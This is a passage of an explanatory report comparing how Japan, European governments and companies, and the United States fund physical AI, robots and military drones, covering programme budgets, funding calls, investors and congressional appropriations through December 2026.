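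The plan provides for tight financial oversight, and METI intends to publish the review results, except for confidential details. But when the ministry published the plan in April 2026, it had not set the performance targets or a target for how much private money the project should attract. It had set a target of 30 papers at major conferences in the first year. It also wants 80% of the companies that work on physical AI and receive a certain level of state support to use the model by fiscal 2030, and it could help meet that target through its choice of which companies to support. None of the plan's indicators measures whether robots built on the model are safe.

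The timing could also make the funding hard to stop. Almost 40% of the possible trillion yen comes in the first year, and the first contract ends three months before the main computing centre is due to open. The reviewers would have to decide on the next contract before seeing what the centre can do, and with much of the money already spent. SoftBank, one of Noetra's founders, says it will provide the company with computing infrastructure. If it charges for this, some of the public money will go to one of Noetra's owners, which gives auditors a good reason to check the prices.

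### Moonshot and other research programmes

Japan was funding robots that learn and act by themselves before "physical AI" became a common term. Its Moonshot programme, which started with about 100 billion yen for all its goals, chose its first robotics projects in 2020. The programme's robotics goal, Goal 3, is to develop, by 2050, AI robots that learn on their own, adapt to their surroundings and work alongside people. An interim target for 2030 is a robot that more than 90% of people feel comfortable with, under certain conditions. The projects include robots for care, for scientific experiments and for work on the Moon or in disaster areas.

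The best-known result is AIREC, a 150 kg humanoid from Waseda University. In a demonstration for Reuters reporters in early 2025, it rolled a man onto his side, as carers do to change nappies and prevent bedsores. Project leader Shigeki Sugano expected such robots to be ready for care homes around 2030, at a price of at least 10 million yen. That is about ten times what the 10.5 trillion yen would allow per robot. AIREC is still a research machine, though METI used a picture of it in April 2026 to illustrate physical AI in care.

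NEDO is now paying for work with similar aims but nearer deadlines. In one project, the company Atom is developing a two-legged humanoid with five-fingered hands from Japanese parts. NEDO's *製造・物流現場の省人化を目的とする、国産双腕二足ヒューマノイド・VLAモデルの研究開発* sets targets of 200 robots, 150,000 hours of usable data, and a success rate of 90% on tasks in familiar conditions and 75% in unfamiliar surroundings, all by September 2029. Atom would start selling the robots in fiscal 2030. A robot that meets the 75% target will still fail one time in four in unfamiliar surroundings, so someone will have to stay nearby.

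Another NEDO call offers up to 10 billion yen over five years for robots that keep learning through touch while they work. Such robots would be useful where materials and positions vary from day to day. They would also be harder to inspect, because they would keep changing after an inspector had approved them.

### Company money

In October 2025 SoftBank agreed to buy the robot business of ABB, a Swiss engineering group, for about $5.4 billion, more than twice the state's award to Noetra. The business makes industrial robots, employs about 7,000 people and had sales of $2.3 billion in 2024. The companies expected to complete the sale in the second half of 2026, or slightly earlier, once regulators had approved it. Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's founder, called physical AI the company's next frontier.

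SoftBank began selling the humanoid robot Pepper in 2015 and stopped making it in 2020, after about 27,000 robots, because demand was weak. It also bought Boston Dynamics in 2017 and sold control of it to Hyundai four years later. Demand is a smaller risk in the ABB purchase because ABB's robots already have thousands of industrial customers. It is still unclear whether SoftBank's AI can make those robots much more independent. In January 2026, SoftBank also led a $1.4 billion funding round for Skild AI, a US company that develops robot foundation models.

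Toyota has put much of its robot research in the United States. In 2015 it promised $1 billion over five years to set up the Toyota Research Institute, which now trains models that control a robot's whole body. The institute works with Boston Dynamics, and in 2025 they showed one of these models controlling the humanoid robot Atlas as it sorted and packed parts. Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, so Toyota is helping to improve a robot that belongs to one of its main competitors. In Japan, Toyota opened a small town near Mount Fuji called Woven City in September 2025, where it tests vehicles and robots among residents.

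Honda presented its walking humanoid ASIMO in 2000 and retired it in 2022 without ever selling it. Its stake in Noetra is an investment in software that many companies are expected to share. Fanuc and Yaskawa, whose robot arms are used in factories around the world, are adding AI to machines they already sell. In December 2025, Fanuc announced work with Nvidia and Yaskawa announced work with SoftBank. The start-up Mujin mainly sells software that lets other makers' robots pick and move goods by themselves. The Fanuc, Yaskawa and Mujin projects may put more autonomous robots to work in the next few years than the humanoid projects will, because their hardware and customers already exist.

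### Drones for the coast

Japan has a very long coastline, and its armed forces are about a tenth short of their intended size. To deal with this, the defence ministry plans to defend the coast with large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines by March 2028, under a plan called SHIELD. The ministry asked for 128.7 billion yen for SHIELD in fiscal 2026, and the cabinet approved about 100 billion, roughly a quarter of the Noetra budget for the same year. Japan planned to import most of the drones at first to get them quickly.

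SHIELD is only part of the military spending on uncrewed systems. The ministry requested about 313 billion yen for all of them in fiscal 2026, four-fifths of the Noetra budget. Its plan for fiscal 2023 to 2027 allows about a trillion yen, the same as the most that Noetra, Japan's biggest civil programme, might get over five years. The military programme started three years earlier. The comparison is approximate because the defence figures count the full value of contracts in the year the ministry signs them, even when it pays later. They also include many drones that a person flies by remote control.

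Japan's growth strategy links civilian and military investment. It calls for research on medium-sized uncrewed boats that can carry out complex missions autonomously, and for faster purchasing from start-ups. It also aims for Japan to produce enough by 2030 to supply 80,000 civilian drones and their key parts, in factories that would also supply the armed forces. One reason for expanding domestic production is Japan's dependence on foreign parts. On 29 June 2026, China added 20 Japanese companies and organisations to its export control list over alleged links to Japan's military build-up. This cuts them off from Chinese rare earths, which manufacturers use in the magnets of robot and drone motors.

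Noetra's model could also have both civilian and military uses. Takaichi named defence among the industries that need physical AI when she launched the project, and Noetra's investors include the arms makers Kawasaki Heavy Industries and Mitsubishi Electric. The Cabinet Office (2026) says the government adopted its first AI plan under Japan's 2025 AI law. That law mainly promotes the technology, while the defence ministry has separate guidelines for AI in weapons. A company that adapts the model for a warehouse robot and a patrol boat would have to deal with both the law and the guidelines.

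## What are European governments and companies paying for?

The European Union reserves little money for robots alone. Horizon Europe, its main research programme, has 61 million euros for robotics topics in its digital calls for 2026 and 2027. That is less than a thirtieth of what Japan's government is paying for Noetra's AI model. Investors and defence ministries provide much larger sums. In June 2026 the German robot maker Neura Robotics announced a funding round of up to $1.4 billion. Germany, France and the United Kingdom each plan to spend billions on drones.

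### From SPARC to Horizon Europe

In 2014 the EU began SPARC, a programme just for robots, in partnership with euRobotics, an association that represents companies and researchers. euRobotics' *A Unified Vision for European Robotics* puts the public budget at about 700 million euros and calls SPARC the largest civilian robotics research programme in the world at the time. The budget covered seven years, and companies were supposed to add three times as much. In 2021 the EU replaced SPARC with a partnership that also covers AI and data.

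euRobotics now wants the EU to treat robotics as a priority of its own, alongside AI. It argues that a robot can take 10 to 15 years to get from research to market, three to five times as long as software, so short research grants and impatient investors both suit it badly. It also asks governments to attract private money through tax incentives and by "streamlining regulations to reduce barriers to innovation".

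Europe's market for industrial robots is weak. *Robotics and AI* (Solaun Boada, 2026) summarises a study by the consultancy Technopolis for the European Commission, the EU's executive. Installations of industrial robots in Europe fell by 8% in 2024 and by another 14% in 2025, to about 73,000. Installations worldwide rose by 11% in 2025. The EU has 231 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, compared with 1,220 in South Korea.

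The Commission's announcements can make its robot budget look much bigger than it is. In January 2026 it opened two calls for research proposals worth 307.3 million euros, and ERA Portal Austria's *EU invests over €307 million in artificial intelligence and related technologies* (2026) mentions robotics alongside quantum technologies, photonics and virtual worlds. The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027* gives a budget for each topic, so the money for robots can be separated out. The same can be done for the 297 million euros in the European Commission's *Commission launches over €290 million to boost EU tech sovereignty and beyond*, from November 2026.

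| Calls opened in | Total (million euros) | Robotics topics (million euros) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 307.3 | 43 | 14% |
| November 2026 | 297 | 18 | 6% |

The 61 million euros is a minimum, because some robot projects could also win money from broader topics, such as AI in factories (30 million euros) or automating the repair and reuse of products (36 million euros). But they have to compete for that money with projects that involve no robots.

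### How a call becomes a prototype

The largest of the three EU robotics funding topics provides 25 million euros for agile robot "platforms" that can work safely with people in factories and services. The Commission published the text in December 2025, and Ideal-ist, a network that advises applicants for EU digital funding, reproduces it on its page *Apply AI*. Officials explained at an information day that "platform" means the robot's body, though projects can develop some software too.

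Applicants then form a consortium, usually of universities, research institutes and companies. Horizon Europe normally requires at least three independent organisations from three different countries. For this topic, they had to be based in the EU or in one of eight other countries, which included the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Israel and South Korea but not the United States or Japan.

Applicants also have to declare who controls them. If the owner is in a country not on the list, both the Commission and the government of the applicant's country must approve a guarantee that protects the EU's interests. For the 2027 robotics topic, Ideal-ist notes that organisations under Chinese control cannot offer this guarantee. This seems to exclude KUKA, one of Germany's best-known robot makers, which the Chinese appliance company Midea took over in 2016 and 2017. In November 2026 the Commission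 added Japan to the list for the same topic, which should help ABB's robot business if it applies under SoftBank's ownership.

Independent experts score each proposal out of 15, with up to five points each for the quality of the research, its likely impact and the plan for carrying it out. The Commission had received 59 proposals by the April 2026 deadline. The experts judged 42 of them good enough to fund, and the applicants behind those 42 requested a total of 499 million euros, 20 times the budget. Only two proposals, both with perfect scores, will get grants, of 12 to 13 million euros each. Four others scored at least 14.

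The Commission has until about mid-December 2026 to sign the grant agreements, a year after it published the topic. According to the Israel Innovation Authority, which helps Israeli applicants, the EU covers 70–100% of a project's costs plus overheads, and an average project lasts three years. The new robots should therefore be ready for testing around the end of 2029.

Even then they will not be products. The EU measures progress on a nine-step scale of technology readiness levels. The projects start at level 2, where researchers have worked out a concept, and must reach level 5, where they have tested the technology in conditions similar to those of its intended use. At level 9, a system has been shown to work in normal operation. The text also calls for touch, proximity and vision sensors that keep people safe in "rare or unpredictable safety-critical scenarios", where it says current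 AI has limitations. So part of the money pays for safety research, but the text sets no safety level for the robots to reach.

The second topic from 2026 is a contest. One consortium gets 18 million euros and sets three technical challenges for factory robots, such as picking and placing parts precisely without help. For each challenge, ten teams receive 200,000 euros each, and the best three then receive 1 million euros each for a final. These payments total 15 million euros, leaving 3 million to run the contest. Ideal-ist lists eight proposals for this topic, far fewer than for the first, and three of them were ineligible.

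The third topic, also worth 18 million euros and open until March 2027, funds technology that is closer to being sold. The winner has to take its technology from level 4 to level 7, a prototype that works in a real setting, and test it at three or more industrial sites. It also has to write a guide for small companies on certification and regulation. A good guide could help companies follow the safety rules as well as buy robots faster.

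### The Apply AI Strategy

The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy*, a plan for spreading AI through industry adopted in October 2025, promises a European Robotics Catalyst to bring robot developers, researchers and customers together. The strategy also plans test centres for robotics skills, and "acceleration pipelines" to coordinate funding from research to use. Progress on the Catalyst has been slow. *From pilots to productivity*, by Adra, the association that is supposed to run the Catalyst, still describes it as "proposed".

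The clearest result so far is GRAIL, a project to build a European robot foundation model. The Commission is giving it more than 40 million euros, according to Eurecat, the Catalan technology centre that leads it. Ara's *Eurecat leads the first European AI project for industrial robots* (2026) dates the announcement to 22 June. Eight days later, Japan chose Noetra to develop a broader model with about fifty times as much money. Most of the extra money is probably for computing.

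GRAIL plans to test its model on at least ten types of robot in more than 25 setups, in industries including cars, aerospace, steel and electronics. It aims for the robots to plan and carry out tasks more autonomously, and lists "human supervision and intervention by design" among its main outputs. These goals can conflict, because a robot that stops to ask for help saves its owner less work.

Europe's public laboratories already have robots that can work without help, though slowly. In September 2026, four robots cleared a breakfast table at the European Parliament in about ten minutes, putting milk in the fridge and filling the dishwasher. *Robots intelligents* (2026), an AFP report in Le Courrier du Vietnam, describes them as fully autonomous but says they sometimes needed several attempts. Serena Ivaldi of the French institute INRIA said the designers put precision ahead of speed so that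 the robots would not jostle the people they assist. Alin Albu-Schäffer, who coordinates the research network behind the event, wants Europe to have a third of the world market for intelligent robots in ten years. Pedro Lima, a robotics professor in Lisbon, said Europe lacked the political will and the money.

The researchers were performing for people who decide on budgets. The EU is negotiating its spending for 2028 to 2034, and the Commission has proposed 175 billion euros for the next Horizon Europe. *Work Programme 2026-27 & Proposal for Horizon Europe 2028-34* (Schröcker, 2026), a Commission presentation, lists 16.9 billion of this for "digital leadership", with no separate amount for robots.

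Industry is also helping to write the next plans. On 30 November 2026 Jim Hagemann Snabe, the European Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, gave the Commission's president a blueprint according to which robotics could become as significant in Europe as the car industry. He is chairman of Siemens, which sells factory automation and would benefit if the Commission followed his advice. Bracy reports in *The EU's push to lead in AI robotics gains steam* that the blueprint is open for public comment. It covers AI governance as well as robots, so the comments could influence both spending and oversight.

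### What national governments add

France has promised the most money for civil robots. In 2021, President Emmanuel Macron presented the investment plan France 2030, which set aside about 800 million euros for robotics, half of it for making robots that use AI. That is more than SPARC's whole public budget. The government planned to invest the money over several years, so the figure doesn't show how much robot makers have received.

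Germany spreads its money over many research programmes. In 2024 its research ministry began funding the Robotics Institute Germany, a network of the country's leading robotics laboratories, with about 20 million euros over four years. The government also made AI-based robotics a priority in its 2025 high-tech strategy. Germany has more industrial robots than any other EU country, but companies bought most of them without a special state programme.

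The United Kingdom mostly pays to close particular gaps between research and use. Its industrial strategy of June 2025 included £150 million for self-driving and connected vehicles and £40 million for "robotics adoption hubs", where companies can get advice and try out robots before buying them. ARIA, a state agency for risky research, is spending £57 million on robot hands and other hardware that could make robots more dexterous. This is more than the EU is paying for GRAIL, although ARIA's project addresses a narrower problem.

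Governments can also become part-owners of robot makers. In 2025 the Italian state's venture capital company led a 70 million euro investment in Generative Bionics, which develops humanoid robots and grew out of a public research institute in Genoa. A government that owns part of such a company profits from its sales and is also responsible for enforcing the rules on its products.

### Drones and other military robots

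Russia's war against Ukraine has made military robots a much larger expense than civil ones. The amounts below are planned spending, and they include many drones that a person flies by remote control.

| Country | Planned amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 10 billion euros | Drones of all kinds "in the coming years", as the defence minister said in October 2025 |
| France | 5 billion euros | Drones, under the military spending law for 2024–2030 |
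| United Kingdom | More than £4 billion | Autonomous systems during the current parliament |

The EU's own defence money goes mainly to research and development. The European Defence Fund has about 7.3 billion euros for 2021 to 2027. By law it cannot pay for lethal autonomous weapons that leave people no meaningful control over strikes on humans. The fund sorts projects by field, such as ground or naval combat, so its total spending on uncrewed systems is hard to work out. EUROGUARD, a partly autonomous patrol vessel, is one of the larger projects and received 65 million euros. An earlier EU programme paid about 31 million euros towards an uncrewed ground vehicle from a group led by Milrem Robotics of Estonia.

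The EU's SAFE scheme, adopted in May 2025, offers governments up to 150 billion euros in loans to buy weapons and other defence equipment, including drones. Each government chooses what to buy with its loan.

The EU is also opening its civil research money to defence. The law that set up Horizon Europe limited the programme to civil uses. In June 2026, however, the EU extended its research and innovation funding to defence and launched a 100 million euro call to help defence companies grow, according to EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call* (2026). Schröcker describes a plan for the EU's innovation council to support defence start-ups from 2028, modelled on DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A company could then use money from the same programme to develop a robot for both warehouses and battlefields.

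### Helsing, Stark and Quantum Systems

German start-ups have gained the most visible new business from this spending. Helsing, founded in Munich in 2021, began as a maker of military AI software and now also builds drones. In February 2025 it announced it would produce 6,000 of its HX-2 attack drones for Ukraine. The HX-2 can navigate and find its target when its signals are jammed, and one operator can control several at once. Helsing says a person stays in or on the loop for all critical decisions, which could mean either that a person must approve each decision or only that a person supervises and can step in.

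In Germany, the parliamentary budget committee has to approve every military purchase above 25 million euros. In February 2026, the defence ministry sought its approval to buy attack drones from Helsing and from Stark, a start-up founded in 2024. The committee approved first orders worth a little over 500 million euros in total, but limited how much more the ministry could spend under the same contracts. A few months earlier, the *Financial Times* had reported that Stark's drone missed its target in all four attempts during trials with British and German forces.

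Quantum Systems, also from the Munich area, mainly makes surveillance drones, which armed forces use to find targets and watch the front. Its co-founder Florian Seibel also helped found Stark, which makes weapons. In 2025 the French procurement agency ordered 1,000 small drones from Harmattan AI, a French company founded about a year earlier. The order helped Harmattan attract investors, and in January 2026 it raised $200 million in a round led by the French aircraft maker Dassault Aviation.

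In 2025 the British government also set aside £350 million to supply Ukraine with 100,000 drones. The same year, Tekever, a Portuguese company whose surveillance drones fly in Ukraine, promised to invest £400 million in the United Kingdom over five years.

### Who is investing in Europe's robots?

European robotics start-ups raised 1.45 billion euros in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024, according to European Business Magazine's *European Robotics Investment Doubles to €1.45bn*. NEURA Robotics' new funding round could bring in almost as much. The company wants to use the money to make several million robots by 2030 and to build "gyms" where robots train. The production target is hard to believe given a forecast, cited by Solaun Boada, that companies worldwide will install 806,000 industrial robots from all manufacturers in 2029.

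The $1.4 billion for NEURA Robotics is also a maximum. *Robotics Company Sets New German VC Financing Record* (2026), from Germany's trade promotion agency GTAI, says the round "could" bring in that much. The Next Web's *NEURA Robotics raises up to $1.4B in record robotics round* reports a valuation of about $7 billion.

Wayve, a London company that develops AI for self-driving cars, raised $1.05 billion in 2024 in a round led by SoftBank. In February 2026 it raised another $1.2 billion, and Uber promised up to $300 million more if Wayve meets certain goals. Wayve's software learns to drive from examples, and the company wants to sell it to many carmakers.

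These companies don't usually publish how much each investor paid, so the exact share from outside Europe is unknown. The lists of investors give a rough idea:

| Company and round | European investors include | Investors from elsewhere include |
|---|---|---|
| Neura, 2026, up to $1.4 billion | Bosch, Schaeffler, European Investment Bank | Tether, Nvidia, Amazon, Qualcomm |
| Wayve, 2026, $1.2 billion | Balderton, Mercedes-Benz, Stellantis | SoftBank, Nvidia, Microsoft, Eclipse |
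| Helsing, 2025, 600 million euros | Prima Materia, Saab | General Catalyst, Lightspeed, Accel |
| Quantum Systems, 2025, 340 million euros in two rounds | Balderton, Airbus, Hensoldt | Peter Thiel, who invested earlier |

Four of the ten investors that Neura names are from outside Europe, including some of the richest. Prima Materia, the European investment company of Spotify's founder Daniel Ek, led Helsing's largest round, but the US firm General Catalyst led the two rounds before it. Quantum Systems relies most on European money. Several of these investors are also suppliers or customers. Nvidia, for instance, sells the processors that Neura and Wayve use, so some of its investment may return as sales.

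The European Investment Bank belongs to the EU's member states, so Neura's funding round is partly public money. Like the Korean and Japanese governments, the bank could attach safety conditions to its money. Neura's private investors could too, but they have less reason to publish what they learn.

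## What is the United States government paying for?

In April 2026 the US Defense Department asked Congress for $54.6 billion for one office that develops and buys drones and other uncrewed systems. That is about 25 times what South Korea's government proposed to spend on physical AI in 2027. By 8 December Congress had not provided the money, and nearly all of it depended on a bill that leading members of both parties no longer expected to pass. Congress has provided smaller sums for military robots, but they still amount to billions of dollars. Civil agencies spend much less, mostly on research.

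### The goal Congress set in 2000

In October 2000 Congress used its yearly defence policy law to set a goal that a third of the aircraft that strike deep inside enemy territory should be uncrewed by 2010, and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. John Warner, the Republican who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, hoped this would save soldiers' lives. The law called for "remotely controlled" technology, which a person operates from a distance, and did not ask for autonomous machines.

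The armed forces missed both goals. In 2006 the Pentagon ended a joint Air Force and Navy programme to develop uncrewed combat jets, and in 2009 it cancelled Future Combat Systems, an Army programme that was to include several uncrewed vehicles. The number of drones still grew quickly. By 2012 the armed forces had about 7,500 uncrewed aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service, but more than 5,000 of them were Ravens, small surveillance planes that soldiers launch by hand.

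The goal did more for civil robots. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted better driverless vehicles to help meet the goal. In 2004 it offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert fastest. No vehicle got further than eight miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year, and Stanford University's team won $2 million. Several engineers from these races later worked on Google's driverless cars, now Waymo.

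DARPA, the US defence research agency, also paid Boston Dynamics to build the first versions of Atlas, the humanoid that is now Hyundai's most valuable robot. They were for a disaster-rescue contest, which a team from KAIST in South Korea won in 2015.

### Why Replicator stalled

In August 2023 the Pentagon tried again to field uncrewed systems in large numbers. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, which aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous machines within two years to offset China's larger forces. The Pentagon calls such machines "attritable", meaning that commanders can accept losing them. It planned to spend about $1 billion over two fiscal years. Task & Purpose, a military news site, reported that the Pentagon requested $500 million of this for 2025. After two years, it had delivered hundreds of machines.

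Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*, an opinion article, blames the Pentagon's choice of products and its purchasing process. The drones had persistent faults, fitted badly with the military's command systems and cost too much to make in large numbers. Many of the systems that companies offered were unfinished or existed only as concepts. The article also faults Replicator for not buying software that could direct large swarms of different drones. The Pentagon did hire companies to develop such software in November 2024, more than a year into the two-year programme.

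The Navy had similar trouble with uncrewed boats. Reuters reported that one boat stalled during a test off California in the summer of 2025. While officials were trying to fix the software, another boat ran into it and jumped over its deck.

Replicator also had no budget line, so officials had to keep taking money from other programmes, and large transfers need the consent of congressional committees. Members of Congress complained that they could not see what the drones would cost over their lifetime. Funding Replicator this way slowed it down, but it also meant that people outside the Pentagon regularly asked about it.

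In late 2025 the Pentagon made Replicator part of the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). The group received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026.

### A request for $54.6 billion

The Pentagon's request for fiscal 2027 was about 240 times as large. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes the increase as apparently the biggest in one year for any defence programme or office.

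That comparison exaggerates the growth, because DAWG's budget would now include work that other offices used to pay for. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the money was for "all unmanned efforts". For fiscal 2026, the whole department requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*. Compared with that request, the increase is about fourfold. This estimate is still rough because the Pentagon requested another $21 billion outside DAWG for counter-drone weapons, munitions and advanced aircraft, some of them pilotless.

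DAWG's part of the $1.5 trillion defence request is 54.6 / 1,500, or about 3.6%. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* shows how unevenly the Pentagon divided it between the two halves of its budget:

| Part of the request | Whole department (billion dollars) | DAWG (billion dollars) | DAWG's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary yearly budget | 1,150 | 1.0 | 0.1% |
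| Reconciliation | 350 | 53.6 | 15.3% |
| Total | 1,500 | 54.6 | 3.6% |

Most US spending bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome opponents' delaying tactics. Reconciliation is a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by simple majority, so the governing party can pass it without opposition votes. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said the department had put DAWG's money in reconciliation because that would give it more freedom over when to spend the money. He added that the procedure suited one-off increases and technology that changes quickly.

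The Pentagon also asked for $20.2 billion for its Office of Strategic Capital, which lends to manufacturers of critical technology, including autonomous mobile robots. All but $216 million of that was to come through budget reconciliation.

### Is the money for research or for weapons?

All $54.6 billion is nominally for research and development. Hurst called DAWG a "pathfinder" that tests companies' drones and the software for coordinating them, and said the armed services would run many of the programmes themselves. Officials described the $53.6 billion in broad categories: autonomy, drone platforms and "contested logistics", which means supplying troops while an enemy tries to prevent it.

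A large part of the money would buy equipment. The official who spoke to Task & Purpose said it would pay for procurement, operations, maintenance and training. Spending on these would be highest in the first years and then fall, to keep factories working without making too many drones. Hurst told reporters that the money for drones and counter-drone weapons was "all going into existing systems and technologies".

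Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helps plan the Pentagon's budget, explained why officials had still chosen the research label. Drones now change within weeks, and the Pentagon can buy equipment with research money as long as it doesn't usually buy large batches of one item. This argument is reasonable for small batches of new designs, but it is harder to apply to $53.6 billion.

Whether spending is labeled procurement or research affects oversight. In the procurement budget, Congress can normally see how many of a weapon it is paying for and at what price, while research budgets usually describe projects and their costs. Members could find it hard to tell how many armed drones DAWG's money would put into service, or how many of those could select their own targets.

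Staffing is also a problem. Defense One points out that an office that managed $226 million in one year doesn't have the contracting officers, lawyers and programme managers to spend $54.6 billion in the next. DAWG would have had up to five years to spend the reconciliation money, which would have helped. But many of the same people also check whether companies have delivered what they promised, so each of them has more to check if the budget grows much faster than the staff.

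### What Congress did with the request

Senior Republicans doubted the plan early on. Insinna (2026) reports in *'Not an option'* that on 9 June Mitch McConnell, who leads the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, expected no further reconciliation bill. Susan Collins, who chairs the full Appropriations Committee, agreed. Republicans had already used the procedure in 2025 to pass a law that included about $150 billion for defence, and were using it again for immigration enforcement.

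The next day the House Appropriations Committee released its own defence bill, with $1 billion for DAWG, the same amount the Pentagon had requested in the ordinary budget (Insinna, 2026, *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*). The committee approved the bill on 24 June by 34 votes to 27 (*Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*, 2026). In July, House leaders were promoting a smaller package with $73 billion for the Pentagon and intelligence agencies. Defence hawks wanted much more (Sivak and Touchberry, 2026, *Senate GOP skeptical of House's defense bill push*). DAWG's reconciliation money would have taken almost three-quarters of the $73 billion.

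Democrats won the House in the November elections and take control in January 2027. *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (McDougall, 2026) reports that the Democrat expected to lead the House Armed Services Committee was soon talking about a $1 trillion cap on defence spending. Republicans had a few weeks left to pass the $350 billion by themselves, but House Republicans said they would not accept it without spending cuts, according to *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* (Santaliz, 2026). Mike Rogers, the Armed Services Committee's current Republican chairman, said the bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). On 23 November Chris Coons, the top Democrat on McConnell's subcommittee, said Congress was out of time to pass it.

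### The senators' alternative

In mid-November the Senate's appropriators proposed moving nearly $69 billion of the Pentagon's one-off requests into the ordinary budget, which would pay for some of the drones without reconciliation. *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the bill, lists $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them. That sum includes an "additional" $3 billion for DAWG, spread across the armed services, and $2 billion for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force.

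If the senators also kept the $1 billion from the ordinary request, DAWG would get $4 billion. That is about 7% of what the Pentagon requested for DAWG and 18 times what DAWG had in fiscal 2026. The bill's total nearly equals the ordinary budget request, so the senators must have taken the extra money from other military programmes.

The *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* gives their reasons. Companies invest in factories when they expect steady orders, and neither one-off money nor temporary funding laws give them that confidence. The one-off money had also been slow to reach contractors. Almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 law, the Pentagon had committed only half of it. Hurst might answer that this is the freedom he wanted, but the delay is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's argument that it has to keep up with drones that change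 every few weeks.

The senators also added reporting requirements so that they would get budget details sooner. They have some reason to insist, since the Pentagon failed its ninth audit the same month. The Senate bill would give DAWG less money. Congress would also review DAWG more often, because an ordinary appropriation comes up for a vote every year, while DAWG could have kept spending reconciliation money for up to five years.

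The text of that bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), was still a draft for the committee's use when the appropriators released it. Neither it nor the House bill had become law by Tuesday 8 December, when House appropriators proposed extending the government's temporary funding from 11 December to 19 March 2027. Rosenberg (2026), in *Johnson Pushes Narrow Funding Plan as Thune Races to Finalize Megabill*, reports that their plan would fund military construction, veterans and Congress for the full year, but not the rest of the defence budget. Senate leaders wanted a bigger package that included defence.

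President Trump repeated his call for $1.5 trillion at a defence forum in California that weekend. Officials there were discussing a much smaller increase to replace munitions (Cohen, 2026, *BGOV Budget*). Todd Harrison, a budget expert at the American Enterprise Institute, saw "zero" chance of Congress approving even the $1.15 trillion (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*).

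| Money for DAWG | Amount | Position on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | $225.9 million | Provided |
| Fiscal 2027, ordinary budget | $1 billion requested | $1 billion in a House committee's bill, at least $3 billion in a Senate draft, neither of them law |
| Fiscal 2027, reconciliation | $53.6 billion requested | Not provided, and little prospect of a bill |

Temporary funding laws normally continue the previous year's rate of spending and forbid new programmes. DAWG was therefore probably still funded at a rate of about $226 million a year eight months after the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for it.

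Congress also passes a defence policy bill, which authorises programmes but doesn't pay for them; they need a separate appropriation. The Senate committee's version for 2027 would create a command for robot warfare under a four-star general (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*).

### Military robots that Congress has paid for

DAWG is only one of the offices that buy military robots. The 2025 reconciliation law provided about $5 billion to develop and build uncrewed boats and submarines, and $1.4 billion to expand US production of small drones. Many of the small drones need a pilot, so not all of this money is for autonomous robots.

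The same law set aside $174 million for a proving ground where the armed forces can test autonomous systems, less than 3% of what it provided for the boats, submarines and small drones. The proving ground is still one of the clearer cases of investment funding supervision as well as robots, provided that the people running it can delay a weapon that fails its tests.

### Civil research

In 2011 President Barack Obama announced the National Robotics Initiative, in which the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies offered up to $70 million in the first year for robots that work beside people. The NSF later replaced it with a standing programme called Foundational Research in Robotics, which accepts proposals on any robot that combines substantial computing with a complex body. It also supports a few large centres. In 2024, for example, it gave a group led by Northwestern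 University $26 million over five years to develop robot hands, about a third of what the British agency ARIA is spending on similar hardware.

Federal agencies add up their spending on "intelligent robotics and autonomous systems" research each year. In the early 2020s the total was a few hundred million dollars, including some defence research. The president's requests have been a poor guide to what the NSF and DAWG would get. For fiscal 2026 the Trump administration proposed cutting the NSF's overall budget by more than half, but Congress provided $8.75 billion, only slightly less than the year before. The administration requested an enormous increase for DAWG, which Congress has so far withheld.

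Some civil money goes directly to factories and testing. The ARM Institute in Pittsburgh, which helps manufacturers adopt robots, started in 2017 with $80 million from the Pentagon and a larger promised contribution from companies, universities and local governments. The National Institute of Standards and Technology develops standard tests for robots, such as obstacle courses for bomb-squad robots. Buyers can use the results to compare robots before relying on them.

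NASA pays for some of the most independent robots because radio signals take too long for anyone to steer them from Earth. The Perseverance rover, part of a $2.7 billion mission, has done almost 90% of its driving on Mars with its own navigation software. Dragonfly, a $3.35 billion drone that NASA plans to launch in 2028, will have to fly by itself on Saturn's moon Titan, where a signal from Earth takes more than an hour to arrive.

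People still supervise these machines closely, but mostly in advance. In December 2025 NASA engineers let Anthropic's AI model Claude plan two of Perseverance's drives. Before sending the commands, the engineers tested them on a simulated copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. A team can do this for one rover that drives a few hundred metres in a day, but it would be far harder for the thousands of drones that the Pentagon wants.

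The Energy Department has long used robots to handle radioactive waste and is now also paying for laboratories that run experiments by themselves. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a plan to speed up science with AI, and told the department to review its robotic laboratories. The next month the department announced more than $320 million for the mission, part of it for robotics and automation.

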